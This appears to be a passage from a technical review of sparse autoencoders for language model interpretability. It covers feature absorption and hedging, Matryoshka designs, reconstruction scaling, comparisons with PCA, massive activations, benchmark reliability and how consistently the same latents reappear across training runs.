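Shi and colleagues warn that the usual derivation compares only a narrow family of autoencoders, so it does not prove that the best possible autoencoder absorbs. The table has the same limitation. Dorrell partly addresses this limitation by showing that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent is active only when another latent is. The faithful dictionary violates this condition because its latent for f₂ is active only when the latent for f₁ is. However, the proof assumes an ideal encoder, which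 real autoencoders lack.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues describe a broader set of dictionaries in which the average rate was as high as about 0.35. These rates come from a first-letter spelling task with an unusually clear hierarchy, so rates for other features may be quite different. The original measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates.

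### Matryoshka autoencoders

Narrowing a dictionary to reduce absorption makes hedging worse. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) try to get both general and specific latents from one dictionary. They put the latents in a fixed order and define nested groups, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the input without help from later latents, and the training loss is the sum of the groups' errors.

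Suppose the first group in our example contains only the latent for f₁. If that latent is inactive on f₁ + f₂, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2 instead of 1. This adds 0.1 to the average loss. With λ = 0.1, the sparser code lowers the sparsity penalty by less than 0.02, so absorption now increases the total loss.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the original problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer responded to it. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka version kept its general latents active and recovered the true directions almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, it had much less absorption than other designs but a slightly higher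 FVU. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the Matryoshka version's results on standard tests hold steady or improve with width, but that it does not remove these problems completely.

Hedging returns in the early groups because each is a narrow autoencoder. In the example, the first group has one latent for two correlated features, so its error is lowest when that latent points 17 degrees away from f₁. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The first three groups are undercomplete, though the whole dictionary is 14 times overcomplete.

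Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, whereas absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by giving the early groups less weight in the loss. This worked almost perfectly on artificial data in which three specific features were equally common. When one was much more common than another, no single weight worked for all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The resulting dictionary did better on several tests than both an ordinary dictionary and a standard Matryoshka one. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, however, giving the early groups more weight worked better, and the researchers could not explain why.

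### How much reconstruction improves

The reconstruction error behaves much more predictably than the latents. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula for the FVU in terms of the number of latents, m, and the number active at once, k. For k = 32 it reduces to roughly

FVU = 1.49 × m^(−0.163) + 0.20

Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by about 11%. Going from 16,384 latents to 131,072 lowers the FVU from 0.51 to 0.42. With k = 128, the same increase lowers it from 0.43 to 0.34, so extra latents help proportionally more when more of them can be active. The formula applies only when k is well below the activation's dimension.

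The constant 0.20 is the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which extra latents reduce so slowly that the error looks fixed. The constant can't hold at every width, since an infinitely wide dictionary could copy every input with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues also caution against comparing dictionaries of different widths by their error, because a wider code can carry more information at the same k.

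Wider autoencoders also take more compute to train, because each token requires more computation and more tokens are needed. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.65, or about 57% more for each doubling of width. Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

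The evidence on whether wider dictionaries are more useful is mixed. Gao and colleagues found the single latent that best predicted each of 61 properties, such as sentiment and language, and the predictions generally improved with width. That test may favour wide dictionaries because they offer more latents to choose from. Bussmann and colleagues say that splitting and absorption often make wider dictionaries of the usual kinds worse at practical tasks, such as removing one concept without damaging others.

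### Is there a correct size?

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether small dictionaries only give a coarser version of what large ones contain. They used two dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They compared each latent in the larger dictionary with its closest match in the smaller one, then added it to the smaller one to see whether the reconstruction improved.

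| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Latents that reduced the error | Latents that increased it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine similarity above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a latent from the group of 657 without a close match almost always reduced the error, and adding all of them reduced it by nearly 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent. Adding most of the other latents increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information and the reconstruction then counted it twice. Replacing their counterparts in the smaller dictionary with these latents, instead of adding them, usually made the code sparser. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.7 threshold for a close match is somewhat arbitrary, but the difference between the groups is too large to depend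 much on its exact value.

The smaller dictionary therefore lacks some features altogether, as well as being coarser. Bussmann and Leask also combined the unmatched latents from several sizes into one dictionary and retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary with 98,304 latents. But these combined dictionaries have far more active latents (an L0 of 110 compared with 44 in one case), so the comparison is not fair.

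Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents in large dictionaries are basic units or can be broken down further. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 latents and about four active at a time, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 Small dictionary. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of the second autoencoder's directions closely matched latents in a small dictionary trained directly on the activations. They conclude that no single width gives a dictionary that is unique, complete and made of basic units.

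The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones contain compounds. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of "Einstein" is not a sum of those parts. Even a perfect breakdown would not show that the model has no Einstein feature. Bricken and colleagues argue that features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. If so, a real Einstein feature would overlap with the features for scientists and Germany. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and none of the very largest dictionaries.

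They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. For example, the GPT-2 Small dictionary with 768 latents has a latent for weekdays in general, which would be more convenient for finding text that mentions any weekday. The dictionary with 49,152 latents has latents for individual days, which would be more convenient for studying how the model distinguishes Monday from Tuesday.

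## Principal components and sparse latents compared on language models

Several groups have compared PCA and sparse autoencoders on the same language model activations. PCA can substitute for a linear undercomplete autoencoder because the best linear autoencoder learns the same subspace, and PCA also gives specific axes that researchers can describe or edit. Few researchers have tested non-linear undercomplete autoencoders on these activations, so there is little evidence about how they compare.

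For the same number of active latents, sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations far more accurately than PCA. Their advantage is smaller when the goal is to find or change one particular concept, and on some tasks PCA does better.

### Which directions are easier to describe

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison on Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They scored directions much as Bricken and colleagues scored latents, except that GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicted the values from them.

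The researchers scored 150 directions from each of five sources: sparse autoencoders with 1,024 latents, PCA, the original coordinates, random directions, and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as unlike a bell curve as possible. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong would produce such a direction.

In the early layers, the sparse latents scored much higher than everything else, but their lead shrank with depth. They scored about the same as ICA in layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in layer 5, the last layer. The latents may really be worse in later layers, but the scoring method could also be responsible. It is based only on which text activates a direction, and many directions in later layers are easier to describe by their effect on the next token. For example, one latent in the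 last layer makes the model predict a closing parenthesis.

PCA could have been at a disadvantage simply because a principal component is positive on roughly half of all tokens. A sparse latent is active on few, and rarely active directions may be easier to describe. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues tried versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the strongest components for each token, as many as the sparse autoencoder used on average. Limiting the components in this way closed only a small part of the gap.

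ICA performed best of the alternatives, and the comparison may understate how well it can work. It converged so slowly that the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activations. Barez and colleagues report that Liu and Han got ICA to perform about as well as sparse autoencoders in 2026, and that the earlier results may reflect implementations poorly suited to neural network activations.

Cunningham and colleagues also varied the width of the dictionary. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored similarly to larger ones but reconstructed the activations less accurately. An undercomplete autoencoder can therefore have latents that are easy to describe, as long as its code is sparse.

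### Changing a name with as few edits as possible

A direction can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the latents affected the model's behaviour, Cunningham and colleagues edited activations in Pythia-410M, whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. They used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob".

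They first ran a second version of the sentence, with Vanessa in place of Bob, and recorded the latents at one layer. Then they ran the original sentence and changed some of its latents to the recorded values. If zⱼ is the original value of a latent and z′ⱼ the recorded one, the edited activation is

x′ = x + Σ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)vⱼ

where the sum covers only the latents they chose to edit. An automatic search decided which latents to edit first. After each edit, they measured how far the model's predictions still were from its predictions for the Vanessa sentence, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

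Editing sparse latents took fewer edits to reach a given distance than editing principal components, and changed the activation less in total. This would be expected in an idealised case where one latent stands for Bob and another for Vanessa, because two edits are then enough to swap the names. Principal components need not line up with either name. If the two activations differ equally along all 1,024 components, editing 100 of them removes only about a tenth of the squared distance.

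As a control, the researchers trained a dictionary with no sparsity penalty, and it lost the advantage over PCA. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity, rather than width, makes the edits precise. The scores of the undercomplete dictionaries also support this, since those dictionaries were narrow but trained with the penalty. However, the two results come from different tests on different models, and the editing test covers a single, very simple task.

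A stronger sparsity penalty also made the latents capture less of the activation, so even editing many of them left the predictions further from the target. PCA avoids this problem because editing all 1,024 components replaces the whole activation.

### Reconstruction with 64 numbers per token

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the reconstruction error of TopK autoencoders with that of two versions of PCA. They trained the autoencoders on the middle layers of several models, with four times as many latents as dimensions and 64 latents active at once. The first version, fixed PCA, uses the same 64 components for every token, as an undercomplete linear autoencoder with 64 latents would. The second picks, for each token, the 64 components with the largest values.

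The table gives the FVU outside the first principal component, which holds so much of the variance that including it would hide the differences.

| Model | Fixed PCA | PCA chosen per token | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on all nine models in this comparison. The middle column helps explain this because PCA with components chosen per token is also a sparse code, whose dictionary is the principal components. On GPT-2 Small, choosing the components for each token lowers the FVU from 0.54 to 0.36, and a learned, overcomplete dictionary lowers it to 0.14. On Llama, the learned dictionary accounts for most of the improvement.

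The comparison is not quite fair, because the three methods use different amounts of information to encode an activation with 64 numbers. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and its dictionary has 3,072 latents. Fixed PCA uses the same components for every token, so it needs no bits to identify them. By the earlier count of combinations, identifying the selected components or latents takes about 313 bits per token for PCA chosen per token and about 445 for the sparse autoencoder. If each of the 64 values takes another 8 bits, the totals are 512 bits for fixed PCA, 825 for PCA chosen per token and 957 for the sparse autoencoder.

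A sparser code removes this advantage. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 Small, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries of the same size with only 32 active latents. This code needs about 509 bits, slightly less than fixed PCA: 253 to identify the active latents and 256 for their values. Its FVU was 0.18, a third of fixed PCA's and half that of PCA chosen per token. The experiment used different test data, but the 64-latent version scored 0.15 on those data, close to the 0.14 in the table. If the values were stored less precisely, fixed PCA would need fewer bits than this code, but PCA chosen per token would still need more.

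The table's figures come from training-set activations, which could favour the autoencoder because it has many more weights to fit. On new text, though, its FVU was still 0.14 on GPT-2 Small and only slightly higher on Llama. PCA had a small advantage because it used all 64 components for the variance being measured, whereas the autoencoder also had to reconstruct the first component.

### How one direction can distort the results

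In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so a few such tokens can account for most of it. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. That direction then has a variance of 9,900, which is 93% of the total if the other 767 directions each have a variance of 1.

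Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. If w is its share, the ordinary FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along the component) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the first component's share of the variance, w, is 0.9989. The autoencoder reconstructs this component almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The ordinary FVU is therefore about 0.0011 × 0.33, or 0.0004, which suggests a nearly perfect reconstruction. A linear autoencoder with one latent would also appear excellent, with an FVU of 0.001, even though it would reconstruct nothing outside the first component.

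The component also affects which latents the autoencoder learns. Let v be its direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. One latent pointing along v could represent the component, but so could two latents that each point 60 degrees away from it:

v₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and v₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

If both have the value a, the u parts cancel and the sum is av. Any other perpendicular direction could replace u equally well, so another training run can produce quite different latents. TopK only limits how many latents are active, so it doesn't penalize using two latents instead of one if there is room for both. An L1 penalty is higher for the pair, because their values add up to 2a rather than the single latent's a.

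The trained dictionaries had between 38 and 106 latents that together reconstructed the first component, about 1% of those in use. Researchers often rank latents by setting each one to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become, which can make these latents look much more important than they are. If we remove v₁ from the pair above, the u part of v₂ no longer cancels, and the reconstruction gains a large error in a direction that may be unrelated to the input. For two latents at 75 degrees from v, removing one causes 3.7 times as much squared error as removing both.

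On GPT-2 Small, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 latents with a close match from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1%. This supports the explanation, because the penalty removes the freedom to rebuild the first component in many ways.

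In the two Gemma 2 models, however, where the first component accounts for 70% to 78% of the variance, about nine in ten of the highest-ranked latents had a match. Several published sets of dictionaries largely avoid the misleading FVU, partly because their makers rescaled the activations or left out the extreme ones before training.

### A linear latent alongside the sparse ones

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan handle the first component separately. They compute its direction once, subtract each activation's projection onto it, train the sparse autoencoder on what remains, and add the projection back to the reconstruction. The result uses a one-dimensional linear code for the first component, like an undercomplete autoencoder with a single latent, and an overcomplete sparse code for the rest.

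In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 34% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% on the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions damaged its predictions 44% less than replacing them with those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Part of this gain comes from using an extra number, since the combined code has 64 sparse latents plus the linear one. When the sparse latents were reduced to 63, 99% of the improvement in reconstruction remained for Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained for three other models. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with the first component. The separate linear latent frees those latents to represent other information.

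With an existing dictionary, it is simpler to exclude latents aligned with the first component from the ranking. Delisle and Tan tried this on Pythia-1.4B, where they edited five latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Editing latents from the original top 50 never worked, but editing latents from the filtered top 50 worked 32% of the time. On Gemma 2 2B, which did not have the ranking problem, both sets worked about 65% of the time.

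Parts of an activation other than the first component may also suit a linear code. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and each pair acts as a single linear latent. When the researchers removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no frequently active latents. This suggests that the frequent latents reflect something in the activations rather than an accident of training. Some of them track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which every token has.

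### Detecting and steering known concepts

Researchers often want to find a particular concept or make a model write about it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AxBench*, using two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each layer they studied. They took the concepts from existing labels of sparse latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

For detection, AUROC measured how well each method separated the two kinds of text. For steering, the researchers added a direction to the model's activations while it answered unrelated instructions. A language model then rated whether the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

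| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA here means the single direction for each concept along which activations vary most across the texts that contain the concept. The sparse latents did somewhat better than PCA on both tasks, but the test provides little evidence about undercomplete autoencoders themselves, because a single direction does not encode the whole activation. The first two methods in the table are supervised, meaning they use labelled texts to find a direction. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

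Poor labels explain most of the sparse autoencoders' low detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the latent that best separated the two groups of texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone could separate most of the texts.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts, but it was slightly worse than PCA for steering. The probe's direction only has to separate the two groups of text, so adding it to an activation may not produce the concept.

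In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched latents to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The latents then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well on several sites as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, had in the original benchmark, but prompting was still better.

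This compares carefully selected latents with a baseline tested on other concepts. The new tags may also have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. Even so, the result shows that a dictionary can contain latents that steer well even when a random sample of its labelled latents steers badly. Finding them required labelled data, so the method lost the main advantage of a sparse autoencoder, which is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to label. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for concepts researchers can specify in advance, and sparse autoencoders for exploration.

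### Locating a variable in a calculation

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers have found where a model stores the carry, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

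The benchmark compares the model's own coordinates, principal components and sparse latents as candidates for the part to copy. In each case, a mask trained on examples selects which of them to include. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, instead learns new directions for the variable from the examples.

Distributed alignment search did best, and the sparse latents did no better than the model's own coordinates. Barez and colleagues note that PCA beat sparse autoencoders in some settings, the reverse of their order in *AxBench*. This may be partly because *AxBench* uses only one principal component per concept, whereas the mask in *MIB* can combine several, so a variable does not have to align with a single component.

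The closest evidence on narrow non-linear codes comes from a contest on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team located variables significantly better by using low-dimensional, non-linear projections of the activations. The contest scored projections on how well they isolated a chosen variable, not on how accurately they reconstructed the whole activation. A non-linear undercomplete autoencoder, by contrast, has to use its few latents for whatever reduces the total error most, which may not include the carry.

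## Whether sparse autoencoders recover real features

People claim that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately, that their latents respond to things people can describe, and that those latents are the model's own features. The first two claims are fairly easy to check, and sparse autoencoders often do well on both, but neither implies the third. The absorbing dictionary in the earlier example reconstructed every input perfectly even though one of its two directions was wrong, and Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that latents can have plausible descriptions even when the autoencoder is trained on a transformer with random weights.

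The third claim matters most to anyone who wants to explain how a model reached an answer. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare the latents with.

### Recovering planted features

The cleanest tests use artificial activations built from directions the researchers chose. In an early test in 2022, researchers drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each input by adding about five of them at random strengths. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty was trained only on these sums, but its decoder directions came to match the original ones almost exactly. This worked for dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as original features. If the penalty was too small, the reconstruction was still good but the directions were wrong.

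The same researchers then tried the method on a small language model, where they could only compare dictionaries with each other. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they found the most similar one in a larger dictionary, and the average cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.4. They could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made the artificial problem much harder by planting 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each input. To help the autoencoders, they matched the settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

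| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With varied frequencies, all four designs had an FVU of about 0.29, so the reconstruction error did not show that one had found about five times as many features as the others. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about two thirds of the variance, although BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

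Almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were common ones, because training minimizes the average error, and missing a feature adds to that error roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurs. Missing the most common feature adds about 20,000 times as much error as missing the rarest. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies, the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest 57% account for only 1.4%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and lose very little accuracy.

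A sparse autoencoder may even use its spare latents for pairs of features instead of rare features. Two independent features that each occur in 3% of inputs occur together in about one input in 1,100, which is more often than most of the planted features occur. A latent for the pair can therefore reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature, although the pair is not itself a feature.

How well these results apply to language models depends partly on how many features are active in their activations relative to the number of dimensions. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, quote a rule from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If K of N features are active, recovering the code takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to K × log(N/K). Using natural logarithms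 and ignoring the unknown constant, this gives 23 for the 2022 test, which had 256 dimensions, and 102 for Korznikov and colleagues' test, which had 100. For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, it gives about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. If the dictionary's size and L0 even roughly match the true N and K, recovering features from the language model is harder than in the first test and easier than in the second.

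The poor results also depend on the training settings. On a separate artificial dataset with correlated and hierarchical features, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries had average cosine similarities to the planted features of 0.31 to 0.50. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports results for 35 autoencoders of five designs, trained on the same dataset with the settings recommended for it. Their averages were mostly between 0.56 and 0.79, which is higher but still well short of full recovery. The two papers measure similarity somewhat differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

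### The right dictionary with the wrong code

An autoencoder can also fail by activating the wrong latents, even when it has learned the right directions. Its encoder computes a code in a single fast step instead of searching for the best one, an approach called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between this code and the best sparse code.

O'Neill and Klindt prove that an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple non-linearity cannot always recover the correct code if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even when the inputs contain enough information to determine that code.

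The three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, which no such encoder can handle together with their pairwise sums, show why. Latent 1 computes w·x + e before the ReLU, where w is its encoder row and e its bias. It should output 1 for each of the inputs v₁, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ + v₃, because all of them contain v₁. These inputs add up to 2v₁, since v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0, so adding the three outputs gives

2(w·v₁) + 3e = 3

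The output for v₁ alone gives w·v₁ + e = 1. Together, the two equations give e = 1 and w·v₁ = 0. The input v₂ + v₃ equals −v₁. Latent 1 should be off for this input, but its output is −w·v₁ + e = 1 for any w and e that satisfy the two equations.

A more powerful encoder can do better. In a small artificial problem with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and Klindt trained encoders to predict the true codes directly. Encoders with a hidden layer consistently beat those without one, and wider hidden layers helped more. But *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

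The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is in a language model. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the trained dictionary and searching for a better code for each input they want to study. This can't repair directions that training has distorted, because the decoder learned them from the encoder's imperfect codes. On GPT-2 activations, stronger encoders gave latents about as interpretable as the simple encoder's, so closing the gap made little difference by that measure.

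### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that could not learn properly. If a test of quality really detects learned features, a version with random parts should do much worse. They built three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, and each must stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8, or 37 degrees, of where it started.
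- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

They tested whether a language model could describe a latent well enough to predict which passages activate it, whether a single latent could detect a concept such as the language of a text, and whether swapping latents could edit one fact without changing others. After a successful edit, the model might output that Paris is in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French.

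The best baseline on each measure scored close to full training: 0.87 compared with 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts (probing), and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | FVU | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
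| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched full training in every comparison. Across three model layers and two designs, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though each version was run only three times.

The pattern in the table fits what each part does. Probing depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder decides, so freezing the decoder hardly hurts it. Editing writes through the decoder, and freezing the decoder lowers the score by 0.17. Descriptions also depend only on when a latent is active, and freezing the encoder made them much worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

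The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it. The rule allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of coming within 37 degrees of a given feature, but it can still align substantially with one. When they tightened the limit to 18 degrees, the editing score fell to 0.68, and with no movement allowed it was about 0.56.

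Still, a dictionary of random directions comes within 0.03 of a trained one at isolating concepts, so isolating concepts is weak evidence of having found features. The small gap is probably due in part to the number of latents, since with 73,728 to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

These results could mean that the trained latents are fairly arbitrary and that a large dictionary of almost any directions would suffice. In support of this, Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training a JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The results could also mean that the tests are too weak to distinguish good latents from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and call their paper a critique of evaluation methods rather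 than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Whether the tests can tell

Chanin's May 2026 audit gives the second reading considerable support. It covers six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection for comparing sparse autoencoders. Chanin reran each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores through training, and checked some of them against artificial data with 16,384 known features.

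Two of the tests failed badly. One starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents for gender. A perfect dictionary with perfect codes scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. In the other, researchers switch off the latents for one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work. Scores on this second test, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how well the dictionary matched the planted features. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as training went on.

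Probing scores tracked the quality of the dictionary much better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the autoencoder had room to learn. But the test became too easy when it allowed 16 latents per concept. Nearly every autoencoder then scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, including autoencoders whose average similarity to the planted directions was only 0.56. A test this easy can't distinguish a mediocre dictionary from a good one, though it can still identify a terrible one.

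The standard one-latent test is also noisy. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between full training and the best frozen baseline, though they averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable in the audit, but it still separated variants of the same design poorly.

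Chanin could not check the description and editing tests against ground truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit. So the random baselines did well on three tests, of which one saturates and the other two have not been validated by anyone. This makes the near ties much weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders. It also removes much of the evidence for them, since earlier work relied on the same kinds of test.

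### Whether the same latents come back

Another approach is to train the autoencoder twice, from different random starting weights, and check whether both runs learn the same latents. They should learn mostly the same ones if the dictionary depends mainly on the model being decomposed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Because latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

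By this standard, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher between ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty than between TopK autoencoders.

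Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One, whose description scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its nearest partner in the other run responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

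Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which latents fail to reappear in other runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. The table compares TopK with two other designs at similar sparsity.

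| Design | L0 | FVU | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.17 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.12 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.11 | 52% | 9.8% |

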